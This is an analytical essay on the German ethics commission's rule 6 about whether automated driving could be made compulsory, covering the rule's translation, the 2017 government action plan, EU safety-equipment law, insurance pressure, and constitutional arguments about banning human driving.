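# The Di Fabio commission on whether automated driving could be made compulsory

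## What the commission said about compulsory automated driving

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving was a panel of fourteen experts that advised the German government on self-driving cars in 2016 and 2017. Rule 6 of the 20 ethical rules in its June 2017 report addresses whether the state may require people to use automated cars if these prove safer than human drivers. The commission called such a requirement ethically questionable if it makes people submit to "technological imperatives". It did not say that compulsion is always impermissible, although some later summaries imply that it did.

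Alexander Dobrindt, then federal transport minister, appointed the commission in July 2016, and it began work that September, according to *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) by Christoph Lütge, one of its members. Udo Di Fabio, a law professor in Bonn and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The other members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, the auxiliary bishop of Augsburg, a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research and the head of the federation of consumer organisations. The presidents of the ADAC, Germany's big motoring club, and of acatech, the national academy of engineering, also belonged to it. Insurers had no seat, which Marcos Lemaitre, an underwriter at a reinsurance company, regretted in the *Zeitschrift für Versicherungswesen* (2017).

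The minister had asked for ethical guidelines on automated driving in general. The commission divided the work among five groups, which covered unavoidable accidents, data, human-machine interaction, the wider context of other technologies, and responsibility for software and infrastructure. No group was devoted to compulsory use, but the commission discussed it in a short, separate chapter of the report as a matter that was not yet topical. Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented the report in Berlin on 20 June 2017, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017).

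The commission concentrated on cars that nobody could yet buy, those at the top two levels of the German car industry's five-level scale. At level 4, the driver can hand the whole driving task to the system in conditions defined by the type of road, the speed range and the surroundings. At level 5, the car drives itself on every road and in all conditions. On a commute from a village to an office in Cologne, a level 4 car built for motorways would drive the motorway stretch and leave the village and city streets to the driver, while a level 5 car would drive the whole way.

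### Rule 6, clause by clause

The German text is in the parliamentary paper in which the federal government sent the Bundestag the report and the government's response (Bundesregierung, 2017). The English text is the transport ministry's translation, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017).

| Part of the rule | German | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Introducing more highly automated systems | kann gesellschaftlich und ethisch geboten sein | may be socially and ethically mandated |
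| Condition | wenn damit vorhandene Potentiale der Schadensminderung genutzt werden können | if it can unlock existing potential for damage limitation |
| Legal duty | eine gesetzlich auferlegte Pflicht zur Nutzung vollautomatisierter Verkehrssysteme | a statutorily imposed obligation to use fully automated transport systems |
| Pressure without a duty | die Herbeiführung einer praktischen Unentrinnbarkeit | the causation of practical inescapability |
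| Verdict on both | ethisch bedenklich | ethically questionable |
| Condition | wenn damit die Unterwerfung unter technische Imperative verbunden ist | if it entails submission to technological imperatives |
| In brackets | Verbot der Degradierung des Subjekts zum bloßen Netzwerkelement | prohibition on degrading the subject to a mere network element |

The first half of rule 6 concerns introducing the systems and the second concerns making people use them, so the two do not contradict each other. "Geboten" means morally called for, while the English "mandated" suggests a legal requirement that the German does not. The rule does not specify who would have this moral duty, but the report's introduction treats the matter as a decision about licensing, so the duty would most likely fall on lawmakers and licensing authorities. Rule 2 requires, at a minimum, that a system promise less harm than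 human drivers cause, which the commission calls a positive balance of risks. The first half of rule 6 therefore means that the state might do wrong by keeping a safer car off the market, but not that the commuter has to buy one or switch the system on. The trade magazine Traffic Technology Today left out the rule's "may" when it reported that automated driving "is ethically necessary" if it causes fewer accidents.

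In the second half of the rule, the commission raises concern about a statutory duty and about a situation that people cannot practically escape. The rule does not specify who creates that situation, so it could be a company as well as a parliament. The word "bedenklich" is fairly mild and means that something gives cause for concern. The commission used stronger language in rule 9, on unavoidable accidents, where it wrote that sorting potential victims by age or sex is "strikt untersagt" (strictly prohibited).

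It is less clear whether the "if" clause limits the verdict or explains it. On a narrow reading, only some duties to use automated systems entail submission to technological imperatives, and only those are questionable. On a wide reading, any duty to let a machine drive is such a submission, and the clause gives the reason for the verdict. The German "wenn" can have either sense. The rest of the report favours the narrow reading. The commission wrote that the general gain in safety cannot *alone* justify making autonomous systems mandatory, which suggests that a mandate could be justified in some cases. Elsewhere it cites compulsory vaccination, without objecting to it, as a measure that lowers everyone's risk.

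The commission did not define a technological imperative. It came closest in a chapter on driver assistance, which contrasts systems that warn drivers with systems that drivers have to obey. Its example is a car that will not start because the driver has skipped the prescribed break after a long trip. A driver who sees a fatigue warning can consider it and drive home anyway, but if the ignition is locked, she cannot make that choice. The commission thought the locked ignition was harder to reconcile with human autonomy, for reasons that are part of its wider case for leaving drivers a choice.

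### The "mere network element"

The bracketed phrase at the end of rule 6 is the only part of the rule worded as a prohibition. The commission did not explain it there, but a passage elsewhere in the report helps explain it. When discussing whether a car may sacrifice one person to save several, the commission invoked the Federal Constitutional Court's ruling on hijacked aircraft, *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006).

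Germany passed an Aviation Security Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an incident in January 2003 in which an armed man circled over Frankfurt's banking district in a hijacked light aircraft. One provision let the armed forces shoot down a plane that attackers meant to use as a weapon. The constitutional court declared the provision void. It held that if innocent people were on board, the state would be killing them as a means of saving others. This would treat them as "mere objects" and breach the constitution's guarantee of human dignity. The court also rejected the argument that the passengers have become part of the weapon, because that view sees human beings "as part of a thing". It held that shooting down a plane carrying only hijackers would not violate their dignity, because they would be answering for their own choices.

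The commission wrote in its summary of the ruling that the innocent would be "zum bloßen Instrument degradiert", degraded to a mere instrument, and robbed of their quality as subjects. Rule 6 uses the noun form of the same verb, along with "bloß" and "Subjekt". The bracket in rule 6 probably draws on the same idea, that a person is a subject who decides and answers for the decision, and that a law must not turn her into a component of a traffic system. This link is an interpretation, since the commission cited the judgment for accident dilemmas and not for rule 6, and Di Fabio was not among the eight judges who signed it.

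The analogy is also limited because the passengers would have been killed, while the commuter would only be unable to steer for forty minutes. The Federal Constitutional Court said that whether the state treats someone as an object depends on the individual case. If the bracket rests on this case law, it fits the narrow reading of the condition better than the wide one, because someone would have to show that a particular duty degrades the people subject to it.

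### What the translation hides

The English version translates the German word "vollautomatisiert" inconsistently. In the German scale, "vollautomatisiert" is level 4 and "fahrerlos", or driverless, is level 5. The translators often rendered "vollautomatisiert" as "highly automated", but in rule 6 they chose "fully automated". In the short chapter on compulsion they used both, "fully" in the heading and "highly" in the last sentence. In a passage on liability, they used "fully automated" for driverless cars. Someone who reads only the English could therefore conclude that rule 6 applies only to level 5. But it also applies to level 4 cars like the commuter's, which has a steering wheel that she still needs in the village.

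The English translation also shifts the meaning of "Privatautonomie". In German law the word means people's freedom to arrange their own affairs, above all by contract, without the state arranging them. Rule 1 makes technological development subject to this principle. The English version uses "personal autonomy", which sounds more like a claim about individual self-rule than about the limits of state planning. It also translates "Unterwerfung" as "submission" in rule 6 but as "subjugation" in a later chapter heading on technical systems, so English readers can't see that the German uses the same word in both places.

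### Four measures that are easy to confuse

**Compulsory safety equipment** is something manufacturers must install. Since 7 July 2026 every newly registered car and van in the European Union has had to carry an emergency brake that detects pedestrians and cyclists, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Drivers pay for the brake but still steer the car. Speed assistance is also compulsory, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires that drivers be able to switch it off. The driver "is always in control" and can override the system, according to the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*. Rule 6 contains no objection to this kind of equipment, and its first half specifically states that introducing automated collision prevention may be called for.

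A **duty to use the automated mode** falls on the driver. The commuter's car would still have its wheel and pedals, but on the motorway she would have to switch the system on and leave it on. This is the legal duty that the commission calls questionable in rule 6. Parliament could make it milder or harsher, for instance by including or omitting a right to take over when she thinks the system is making a mistake. Lütge, a member of the commission, allowed for no such variation in an interview, the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. He argued that people have a basic right not to be obliged to submit to technology, and so it must be possible to deactivate automated control. This is his interpretation; rule 6 contains no such right and attaches a condition that he left out.

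A **ban on human driving** would bar cars steered by people from public roads. The commuter could not then legally leave her village in a level 4 car that drives itself only on motorways, so a ban would require level 5 cars or an automated service that covers her whole route. Rule 6 does not mention a ban. A ban is not strictly a duty to use an automated car, because she could comply by taking the train. But anyone who has to travel by car would have to use an automated one, so the concern behind rule 6 also applies to a ban.

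**Practical inescapability** can arise without a law. The commuter may still be legally allowed to drive, but perhaps manufacturers no longer sell cars with steering wheels, or she can't afford the insurance for human drivers. The commission judged this the same way as a legal duty to use automated driving, and attached the same condition.

### The government's flat promise

On 23 August 2017, the federal cabinet adopted an action plan on the report, according to *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird. The plan includes the sentence "Niemand darf zur Nutzung automatisierter Fahrsysteme gezwungen werden" ("No one may be forced to use automated driving systems").

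The government's action plan drops most of rule 6's qualifications. It turns the commission's concern about compulsory automated driving into a prohibition and omits the condition about technological imperatives. Under rule 6, a minister could defend requiring the commuter to use automated driving on the motorway by arguing that this does not make her submit to such imperatives. That defence would not be available under the action plan.

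The promise also covers more systems than Rule 6 does. Rule 6 applies to fully automated systems, while the plan refers to automated ones, and the commission's report counts even driver-assistance systems as automation. Taken literally, the promise might cover the emergency brake that European law now requires in every new car. The government is very unlikely to have meant that, since its introduction to the plan names levels 4 and 5 as the commission's focus. The promise may be narrower in another respect. The plan does not mention practical inescapability, and it is debatable whether a driver whom high prices push into an automated car has been "gezwungen" (forced).

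The federal government put the promise under public acceptance and dialogue with society, next to a pledge to inform people about the new technology, and not under the item on adapting road traffic law. The promise is a statement of policy with no bill or procedure attached, and a later government can drop it. The government's opening summary of the commission's findings does not mention the concern about compulsion. It repeats the report's remark that responsible people are free to take up technical possibilities but omits the next sentence, in which the commission added that they are also free not to. Bird & Bird listed five of the plan's seven measures in English and left out the one containing the promise.

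## The commission's case for leaving drivers a choice

The reasons behind rule 6 are in part IV of the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), its full report. Chapter 3 deals with drivers who want to overrule the car, and chapter 5 with a legal requirement to use fully automated systems. Both chapters are short and begin with a run of questions, which the commission answered only in part. Put in order, its answers make this argument:

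1. People who take responsibility for their own actions are free to use a technology, and equally free not to use it (chapter 5).
2. Compulsory automation would severely restrict people's opportunities for personal development, including their enjoyment of driving (chapter 5).
3. No ethical rule always puts safety before freedom, so a society has to weigh the two through democratic decisions and basic rights (chapter 3).
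4. Therefore a general gain in safety cannot "solely" justify compulsory automation (chapter 5).

The first two steps establish that people lose something under compulsion, but not how much. Enjoyment of driving is the only concrete loss the commission named in chapter 5, and a commuter who dreads the motorway would not feel it. The commission probably meant more than enjoyment by "opportunities for development", because the phrase, though vague in English, echoes the right to free development of one's personality in the German constitution.

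The conclusion depends on the word "solely", which has a strong and a weak sense. In the strong sense, lawmakers always need a reason besides safety, however large the gain. In the weak sense, safety can be enough, but lawmakers must show that the gain outweighs the lost freedom. The argument supports only the weak sense, because safety may sometimes come first even if it does not always. A parliament could reasonably refuse to compel the commuter to use automated driving if it prevented 5 per cent of deaths on her motorway, but compel her for safety alone if it prevented 95 per cent. To rule that out, the commission would have needed to claim that freedom outranks safety, and it did not.

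The word "general" also leaves open the possibility of compulsion in particular cases. A gain across all traffic is an average, and the case for compulsion may be much stronger in a long tunnel, in thick fog or for someone with convictions for dangerous driving. The commission did not discuss such limited duties.

The commission left the weighing to democratic decision and basic rights, which in practice means that parliament decides and the courts check the result. It also left open whether a driver has an ethical obligation not to drive if that would make the roads safer, a question it had raised at the start of chapter 3. The commuter might therefore have a moral duty to let the car drive even if the law should not force her to.

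### The weight of safety

Under the commission's rule 2, protecting people "takes precedence over all other utilitarian considerations", and the aim is to reduce harm until none is left. A manufacturer could not defend extra injuries by pointing to shorter journeys. But the rule does not settle whether safety outranks freedom, because the commission treated freedom as a matter of autonomy, not usefulness. The rule's test of a positive balance of risks also applies only to machines, and the commission did not add that human drivers should lose their licences once machines drive more safely.

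In rule 4, the commission asked lawmakers to balance "maximum personal freedom of choice" against the freedom and safety of others. The driver's own safety is not part of that balance, so only the effect of her driving on other people limits her freedom.

The Ethics Commission made its largest concession to the safety side in chapter 1.2, where it expected automated driving to make accidents much less likely, save time, reduce stress and give people who cannot drive the use of a car. It compared present doubts with the early fear of electronically controlled lifts, now among the safest means of mass transport. It wrote that, from a purely utilitarian point of view, the advantages at first sight outweigh the risks inherent in the systems. A footnote to the sentence containing "solely" refers back to this chapter. The commission therefore seems to have meant that showing that the benefits outweigh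 the risks is not enough to make the ethical case, since one must also ask how far people may surrender themselves to their machines.

The concession is narrower than it looks, however. The commission considered the risks of malfunctions and outside attacks on connected systems, but left out the value people place on driving themselves, which a utilitarian would also have to count. A utilitarian could therefore agree with all of chapter 1.2 and still oppose compulsion if enough people would hate it.

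### Drivers who endanger other people

In chapter 6, the commission insisted that a tired driver whose ignition is locked must keep the right to decide whether to drive. It compared her with a patient whose care robot forces him to take his medicine instead of just laying it out. Chapter 3 gives the example of a driver who exceeds the advisory speed limit of 130 km/h on German motorways. The commission called this decision objectively unreasonable, but saw the freedom to make it as part of human autonomy. It did not want the state to design deviant behaviour out of large areas of life, supposedly for the citizen's own good.

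These examples work well against paternalism, meaning coercion of people for their own benefit. The patient who refuses his tablets mostly harms himself, unless his illness is infectious, but a tired or speeding driver may kill a cyclist. A pedestrian or cyclist hit at 30 km/h is five times as likely to survive as one hit at 50 km/h, according to *The Automotive Omnibus proposal and the new vehicle subcategory* (2026), a briefing by the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for stricter vehicle standards. About 70 per cent of the people who die on urban roads in the EU are pedestrians, cyclists or riders of powered two-wheelers. Mill's harm principle, that the state may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others, would rule out the care robot but could allow the locked ignition.

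German criminal law already punishes people who endanger others by driving when too exhausted to drive safely, so the commission cannot have been defending a general right to drive tired. Its point is more plausible as an objection to the method of enforcement. Criminal law leaves the decision to drivers and holds them responsible for it, whereas an ignition lock takes the decision away. The lock would also stop a driver with a good reason to set off, such as taking an injured child to hospital.

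Rule 4 and chapter 3 together provide a better reply than the examples do. Since the commission treats the safety of others as one consideration to be weighed, it can admit that the fast driver endangers them and still deny that this automatically outweighs everything else. All road traffic exposes other people to some risk, and lawmakers accept part of it. They could save lives by lowering every speed limit, but they mostly choose not to. The German advisory limit reflects such a choice, since the state could make it binding.

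This reply preserves the commission's conclusion, but autonomy alone is no longer enough to support it. The conclusion now depends on how much danger human drivers add compared with automated cars, and in 2017 the commission had no such figures for cars that were not yet on sale. If the difference were large enough, the same weighing could favour compulsion. The reply is also hard to reconcile with a sentence in chapter 6, where the commission wrote that commands people have to obey are no longer compatible with the concept of an autonomous human being. Earlier in that chapter it had said, more cautiously, that such commands might be a matter for legislative trade-offs, and only this earlier statement is consistent with chapter 3.

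### The vaccination comparison

The commission's remarks on vaccination, in chapter 1.6, are harder to reconcile with its doubts about compulsion. It thought that programming cars to minimise the number of victims could be justified if this reduced the risk to every road user equally. Nobody knows beforehand who will be hurt, so the programming is in the interest even of those who later become victims. The commission saw the same situation in compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance but lowers the general risk and is therefore in everyone's interest.

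The commission did not extend this reasoning to compulsory automation. Doing so is an interpretation of its text, but the argument is easy to construct. Suppose automated cars cause far fewer deaths than human drivers but occasionally kill someone whom an attentive driver would have spared. Nobody can predict who that will be, so if compulsory automation lowers everyone's risk, everyone has a reason to accept it in advance.

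The commission used the comparison with vaccination to argue that programming a car in this way need not breach the constitution's guarantee of human dignity. If the comparison also applies to compulsory automation, then compulsion does not in itself treat people as mere objects, and the bracketed phrase in rule 6 about degrading people to network elements becomes a weaker argument against it. That would remove one objection to compulsion without justifying it. Parliament would still have to weigh the loss of freedom, which the vaccination passage does not discuss.

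The condition of equal measure is also hard to meet. A pedestrian would gain from compulsory automation if the cars around her became safer. A sober, careful driver might gain less, and her own risk could rise if the machine drove worse than she does. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by independent experts for the European Commission, set a related condition that no category of road user, such as cyclists or passengers, should be more at risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. It also applied its safety requirement to each new model and each update, and did not accept an average across all automated vehicles as sufficient. On that standard, good overall figures would not support a law that also made people use the weaker models.

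The burdens also differ. A vaccination intrudes on the body but is over quickly, while a duty to let the car drive involves no physical intrusion but applies on every trip. It is debatable which is worse. In both cases, refusal can hurt other people, because an unvaccinated person can infect them and a human driver can run them over. So the commission cannot dismiss the comparison by calling compulsory automation paternalistic.

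### What European law already makes compulsory

The EU's rules for new cars show where lawmakers now draw the line between compulsion and choice. The regulation by the European Parliament and Council requires manufacturers to install a long list of systems, but it mostly leaves the final decision to the driver.

| Compulsory equipment | What it does | What the driver can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed assistance | Signals that the car is over the limit | Exceed the limit anyway, or switch the system off |
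| Emergency braking and lane-keeping | Brakes or corrects the car's position when a collision threatens | Override either system, or switch each off separately |
| Drowsiness and distraction warnings | Alerts a tired or inattentive driver | Keep driving despite the warning |
| Interface for an alcohol interlock | Makes it easier to fit a lock that tests for alcohol | Drive without the lock, which the regulation does not require |
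| Event data recorder | Stores data from shortly before, during and after a crash | Nothing, since the driver cannot deactivate it |

Speed assistance, emergency braking and lane-keeping switch back on whenever the driver restarts the car. Some speed assistance systems cut engine power at the limit, but the driver can go faster by pressing the accelerator further, according to ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*. The distraction warning became compulsory in all new cars on 7 July 2026, as the European Commission announced. It uses a camera behind the steering wheel and an audible alert, according to Service Public, the French government's information site.

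This is close to what the commission wanted. Its tired driver gets a warning, but her car still starts. The approach can also save many lives. ETSC cites an official impact assessment's estimate that the compulsory systems would prevent more than 25,000 deaths and 140,000 serious injuries by 2038. Anyone proposing compulsory automation would therefore have to compare it with cars that already have these systems, not with unassisted drivers. The off switch may reduce safety, and the EU has been collecting evidence that could help measure this effect. Under the detailed rules adopted by the European Union (2021), approval authorities send the European Commission data on how long drivers leave speed assistance on before switching it off.

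Speed limiters on heavier vehicles are a counterexample. Goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes must have a device that holds them to 90 km/h, even if the driver thinks it reasonable to go faster. ETSC defends this limit on the grounds that heavy vehicles collide with greater force, and opposes a European Commission proposal to exempt some electric vans. Many of the drivers are at work, where the law also restricts choice in other ways. Even so, the limiter is a technical command that drivers have to obey, and it is justified by the danger to others. Such a device is compatible with Rule 4 but contradicts the commission's sweeping sentence in chapter 6.

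The rules for cars could change. The European Commission has promised to evaluate the regulation in 2027, which ETSC (2026) welcomed. Hughes (2026) writes on the car website Jalopnik that the EU could introduce GPS-controlled speed limits as early as 2030. If drivers could not override them, such limits would be much closer to the commands that the Di Fabio commission criticised. They would still differ from its advisory-speed example if they enforced only limits that drivers must already legally obey.

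### Steering, or choosing where and how to travel

Christoph Lütge, the commission member who had said in an interview that people must be able to switch off automated control, later took a more qualified position with six co-authors. In *AI4People* (Lütge, Poszler and colleagues, 2021), a set of guidelines for the car industry, they quoted rule 4 and wrote that no technology or policy can maximise every basic right for everybody. They left policymakers and legislators to decide which right has priority in a conflict.

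They were more definite about overrides. Up to level 3, where the driver must remain ready to take over, they wanted her to be able to do so at any time. At level 4 they would allow it only where it does not undermine the car's safety mechanisms, perhaps after a delay. They considered an override unnecessary at level 5, partly because people who are out of practice might drive badly and because requiring a capable driver on board would exclude many passengers. They would also restrict the override for a driver impaired by alcohol, which is stricter than the commission's treatment of the tired driver. None of this amounts to compulsory automation, since someone can accept a driverless taxi without a steering wheel and still object to a law that allows her no other kind of car.

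The European Commission's experts, Bonnefon and colleagues, described autonomy mainly in terms of movement. They wanted automated vehicles to protect people's capacity to decide about their movements and to pursue their own idea of a good life. They opposed "unreasonable restrictions" on the capacity to move, which implies that some restrictions are reasonable. A commuter who has to let the car drive can still go where she likes, so under this principle she has only a weak claim to drive it herself. The experts did recommend equipping the public to "refrain from using" automated vehicles and services, which resembles the Di Fabio commission's freedom to decline a technology. But that phrase is part of a recommendation on public knowledge of data and algorithms, so it cannot support a general right to refuse.

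Fossa (2022), in *Autonomy and Automation*, argued that the experts' definition combines two kinds of autonomy that can conflict. One is control over driving decisions, such as when to overtake or how much room to give a cyclist. The other is the freedom to pursue a good life through mobility. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, added that control over driving decisions favours cars that share the task with a human. The freedom to pursue a good life often favours full automation, because a blind person could then travel alone and a commuter could read or live further from work. They acknowledged that for some people driving is itself part of a good life.

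This challenges the commission's second step, in which it counted what drivers would lose under compulsion but left out the benefits of automation for people who cannot drive. But the blind passenger gains from being able to use an automated car, and she does not need the law to make her neighbour use one. Her case supports the first half of rule 6, on introducing the technology, much more than it supports compulsion. It would support compulsion only if human drivers on the same roads made automated travel too dangerous or too slow for her.

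A duty to use automated driving would also affect more than steering. Santoni de Sio and Fossa borrowed a scheme from the traffic psychologist John Michon, who distinguished planning the trip from choosing manoeuvres and handling the car. Planning includes choosing the destination, route and vehicle. A ban on human driving would therefore restrict the commuter's freedom to choose how she travels, even if she did not care about steering. A duty that applied only on the motorway would restrict that freedom less, since she could keep her car and drive it elsewhere.

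Santoni de Sio and Fossa added a third kind of autonomy, people's power to influence transport policy. It makes the commission's appeal to democratic decision more concrete, because pedestrians and people who cannot drive have as much at stake as motorists. They cited the social scientist David Collingridge, who complained that officials asked citizens which route a new road should take but not whether they needed the road. A consultation on how quickly to phase in compulsory automation would have the same flaw if nobody had first asked whether to compel people at all.

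## Pressure without a legal duty and the right to drive in German law

A commuter could keep the full legal right to drive and still have no workable alternative to automated driving. The Ethics Commission called this practical inescapability. Rule 6 refers to the "Herbeiführung" (bringing about) of such a state, so the commission probably had somebody's conduct in mind, such as an insurer's pricing or a ministry's road planning. Its report has no chapter on the subject, but elsewhere it discusses insurance tariffs, centrally controlled traffic and the loss of driving skills, each of which could leave the commuter without a choice.

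### Insurance prices

In chapter 3, the Ethics Commission warned the state against engineering deviant behaviour out of people's lives and added that "apparently voluntary schemes" can have a similar impact. Its example was "pay as you drive" insurance, in which the premium depends on data about how the customer drives. Nobody has to sign up, but a driver who declines may pay more. An insurer could likewise charge less if the car's data show that the automated driving system was switched on.

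Rule 15 helps to decide when such an offer stops being voluntary. It lets owners and users decide whether to pass on data from the car, though the German text adds "grundsätzlich" ("in principle"), which the English leaves out. The commission wrote that handing over data is voluntary only if there are "serious alternatives and practicability". It also wanted early action against the "normative force of the factual", the legal theorist Georg Jellinek's phrase for the way an established practice comes to seem binding. It thought that search engines and social networks already had this kind of hold over people's data. Applying rule 15 to steering is an interpretation, but the two overlap here because a commuter who wants the discount has to let the car drive and report that it did.

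Suppose her insurer offers one policy for €40 a month if she lets the car drive itself on the motorway, and a more expensive one if she wants to steer there herself. After paying for the cheaper policy and her other fixed costs, she has €300 a month left. These figures are invented.

| Premium if she steers on the motorway | Extra cost per month | Share of her €300 | Her position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
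| €60 | €20 | 7% | She can easily pay to steer |
| €160 | €120 | 40% | She can pay, but gives up a lot |
| €400 | €360 | 120% | She cannot pay |

A premium of €340 would use up her money, though most people would give in well before that. She can't legally drop her insurance, because Germany requires liability cover for cars. Even if she can't pay the premium, she might avoid automated driving by taking a train or steering along the country road, which the cheaper policy allows. If no train leaves her village and the country road takes two hours, she has no serious alternative, and the price works like a legal duty. A colleague with €2,000 a month to spare could pay the same €400 and keep steering. The commission did not say whose situation counts.

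It is also uncertain whether premiums for human drivers would rise. They mostly reflect the claims those drivers are likely to cause, which safer cars around them do not increase. Premiums might rise if careful drivers switched to automation first and left insurers with a riskier group. Otherwise, automation may only make insurance for automated cars cheaper, and the commuter could keep driving herself at her current premium.

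### Roads for connected cars

The commission compared two designs in chapter 9. In one, the car relies on its own sensors and stored information, so it can share the road with human drivers. In the other, it also receives information from central servers, roadside equipment and other vehicles, such as a warning of a tailback just over the brow of a hill. A further step would be central control of all vehicles, as in rail and air traffic. The commission wrote in rule 13 that nobody could yet tell whether this would be possible or sensible.

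The commission did not spell out how such a system might exclude human drivers, but it could happen gradually. A road authority might first reserve one motorway lane for connected cars because they can safely drive closer together. As more people switched, it might reserve the other lanes too, and later stop maintaining the signs that only human drivers need. The commuter would still have her licence but could no longer drive herself on the motorway. In chapter 5 the commission asked, but did not answer, whether automation threatened a surge of paternalism if drivers could no longer choose to bypass the connected systems.

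The commission raised a different objection in rule 13, calling complete connectivity and central control "ethically questionable" if they cannot safely rule out total surveillance of road users and manipulation of the vehicles. In chapter 9 it added that gains in convenience and safety could not justify the loss of freedom if people could no longer travel unobserved. This was firmer than its position in chapter 5, where it wrote only that a general gain in safety could not "solely" justify compulsory automation. The federal government took up the point in its 2017 action plan, stating that automated systems must not lead to total surveillance.

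Rule 13 would therefore do little to help the commuter if engineers solved the privacy and security problems. The commission itself recommended "privacy by design", meaning data protection built in from the start. A system with perfect privacy could still shut her out, and she would have to rely on rule 6.

### Skills lost through disuse

The commission warned in chapter 7 that people lose skills they do not constantly practise, such as driving and surgery, and can then no longer act autonomously. A commuter who has let the car drive on the motorway for ten years may still have the right to take over but no longer trust herself to merge at 120 km/h.

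Rule 6 fits this case badly because nobody brought the situation about. She chose freely every morning, and no single choice made her lose the skill. The commission offered no remedy. In rule 20 it asked driving schools to teach people to use automated systems, but it did not ask that people stay in practice at steering. One driver can take refresher lessons, but a society that had given up driving would also be short of instructors, so a later parliament could restore the right to drive much faster than the ability. That shortage may be why the commission put the word "irreversible" in the chapter's heading.

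### Di Fabio's interview with Volkswagen

In 2020 Volkswagen asked Di Fabio how the German constitution would treat self-driving cars. CleanTechnica's *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* quotes his answer, in which he summarised the commission's rules more firmly than the commission had written them. He said the state "must promote" new technologies if they lead to significantly lower accident rates, whereas the commission wrote in rule 6 only that introducing them may be called for. He also said the state must not put citizens in a position where they "inevitably have to entrust themselves to automated systems", but left out the condition about technological imperatives. This is the chairman's own statement and does not change the text the fourteen members agreed on.

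The interviewer also asked whether insurers might in effect ban human driving by making it too expensive. Di Fabio called this "certainly possible" if the technology was significantly safer. He said society would then have to decide whether to accept that logic or whether driving oneself was "a basic right that must be defended". Di Fabio is a former constitutional judge and would probably have said so if he thought the constitution already settled the matter.

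The article's author, Jennifer Sensiba, suggests that such a right might follow from the constitution's guarantee of free movement throughout the country. This is her own suggestion rather than Di Fabio's, and she adds that she is not a lawyer.

Di Fabio had worried about pressure from companies before. In *Paternalistisch sind schon die Internetkonzerne unterwegs* ("The internet companies are already behaving paternalistically"), an interview about regulating the internet, Di Fabio and Gelinsky (2018) recommended private autonomy as the guiding principle, as the commission had in its rule 1.

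### Would a ban on human driving be constitutional?

German lawyers usually start from Article 2(1) of the Basic Law, the German constitution. It guarantees the free development of one's personality, and since its *Elfes* judgment of 1957 the Federal Constitutional Court has read it as a general freedom to do as one likes. Driving falls under this freedom, and so does riding a horse in the woods. On the other side is Article 2(2), the right to life and physical integrity, which also obliges the state to protect people from one another. A law that restricts freedom has to be proportionate, which involves four tests:

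1. The law has a legitimate aim.
2. It helps to achieve that aim.
3. No milder measure would achieve the aim equally well.
4. The burden is not out of proportion to the benefit.

Böning and Canny (2021), in *Easing the Brakes on Autonomous Driving*, applied these tests to a law that would let manufacturers build, and consumers use, only autonomous (level 5) cars. Citing the legal scholars Jutta Stender-Vorwachs and Hans Steege, they acknowledged that such a law raises problems under Article 2(1) and under Article 12, which protects the manufacturers' freedom of occupation. But they concluded that it would be constitutional if autonomous cars were significantly safer, because it would protect life and the milder option of letting human drivers share the roads would be less effective.

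The weak point of this argument is the fourth test, which Böning and Canny mentioned but did not work through. A ban passes the third test almost automatically, because if automated driving is safer, any arrangement that lets people steer will lead to at least a few more deaths. So the case for a ban depends on whether the lives saved justify the burden on drivers.

A dispute about cars in Berlin shows how far lawyers disagree on that test. A citizens' initiative, "Berlin autofrei", proposed banning most car traffic inside the railway ring around the inner city, with exceptions for deliveries, people with limited mobility and twelve private trips a year. In 2022 the city's government, the Senat von Berlin, found that the proposal met the formal legal requirements but not the substantive ones. It considered the ban a disproportionate restriction of the general freedom of action, according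 to Hohnerlein (2022) in *Das „Grundrecht auf Autofahren“ als Grenze demokratischer Stadtgestaltung*.

Hohnerlein disagreed. He argued that the constitution gives special weight to the freedoms it names, such as assembly, but not to the general freedom of action, because that covers any behaviour. In his view, courts should check that a restriction has a rational link to a legitimate aim and leave the rest to democratic majorities, which may therefore restrict or ban driving. A legal scholar tried in the 1990s to establish a basic right to drive as a defence against 30 km/h zones, an attempt Hohnerlein described as a curiosity of legal history.

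Even under his lenient standard, Hohnerlein would not let the state ban something merely because it finds the behaviour offensive. He also saw limits on paternalistic laws, so a ban meant only to protect drivers from themselves would be vulnerable. He thought that a severe restriction fails if a much milder one would work nearly as well, so a ban on human driving could fail if human drivers with good emergency brakes and speed assistance caused only slightly more deaths than automated cars.

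The Berlin Constitutional Court declared the initiative admissible on 25 June 2025 (Senat von Berlin, *Entscheidung des Verfassungsgerichtshofs des Landes Berlin vom 25. Juni 2025 im Vorlageverfahren*). Verfassungsblog's *Weg frei für „Berlin autofrei“* (2025) reports that the court found no "basic right to drive" but held that basic rights do protect special mobility needs. This is the closest German ruling to a ban on human driving, and it favours the view that parliament could pass one. But it comes from a state court and concerns an inner city with dense public transport. A nationwide ban would also affect rural commuters, though they could still travel by car if an automated one could take them. Their claim to protection would be strongest if they could not afford such a car or if none could drive on their roads.

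Human dignity, which Article 1 protects, could make a ban harder to defend. Böning and Canny reported an argument that even licensing autonomous cars might conflict with dignity, because people hand their wellbeing over to a machine. Stender-Vorwachs and Steege replied that passengers make a conscious choice, but that reply would not work if the law left them no choice. Eric Hilgendorf, a criminal lawyer and member of the Di Fabio commission, replied that the guarantee of dignity is a last resort against cruelty such as torture. If he is right, a ban would not violate dignity either.

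### The state and the insurer

The Basic Law binds parliament, the authorities and the courts directly to the basic rights, but not private companies. The commuter could therefore challenge a law banning her from steering under Article 2(1), but she could not challenge a €400 charge from her insurer in the same way. Since its *Lüth* judgment of 1958, the Federal Constitutional Court has held that basic rights affect private contracts indirectly, because civil courts have to consider them when interpreting broad legal terms such as "good morals".

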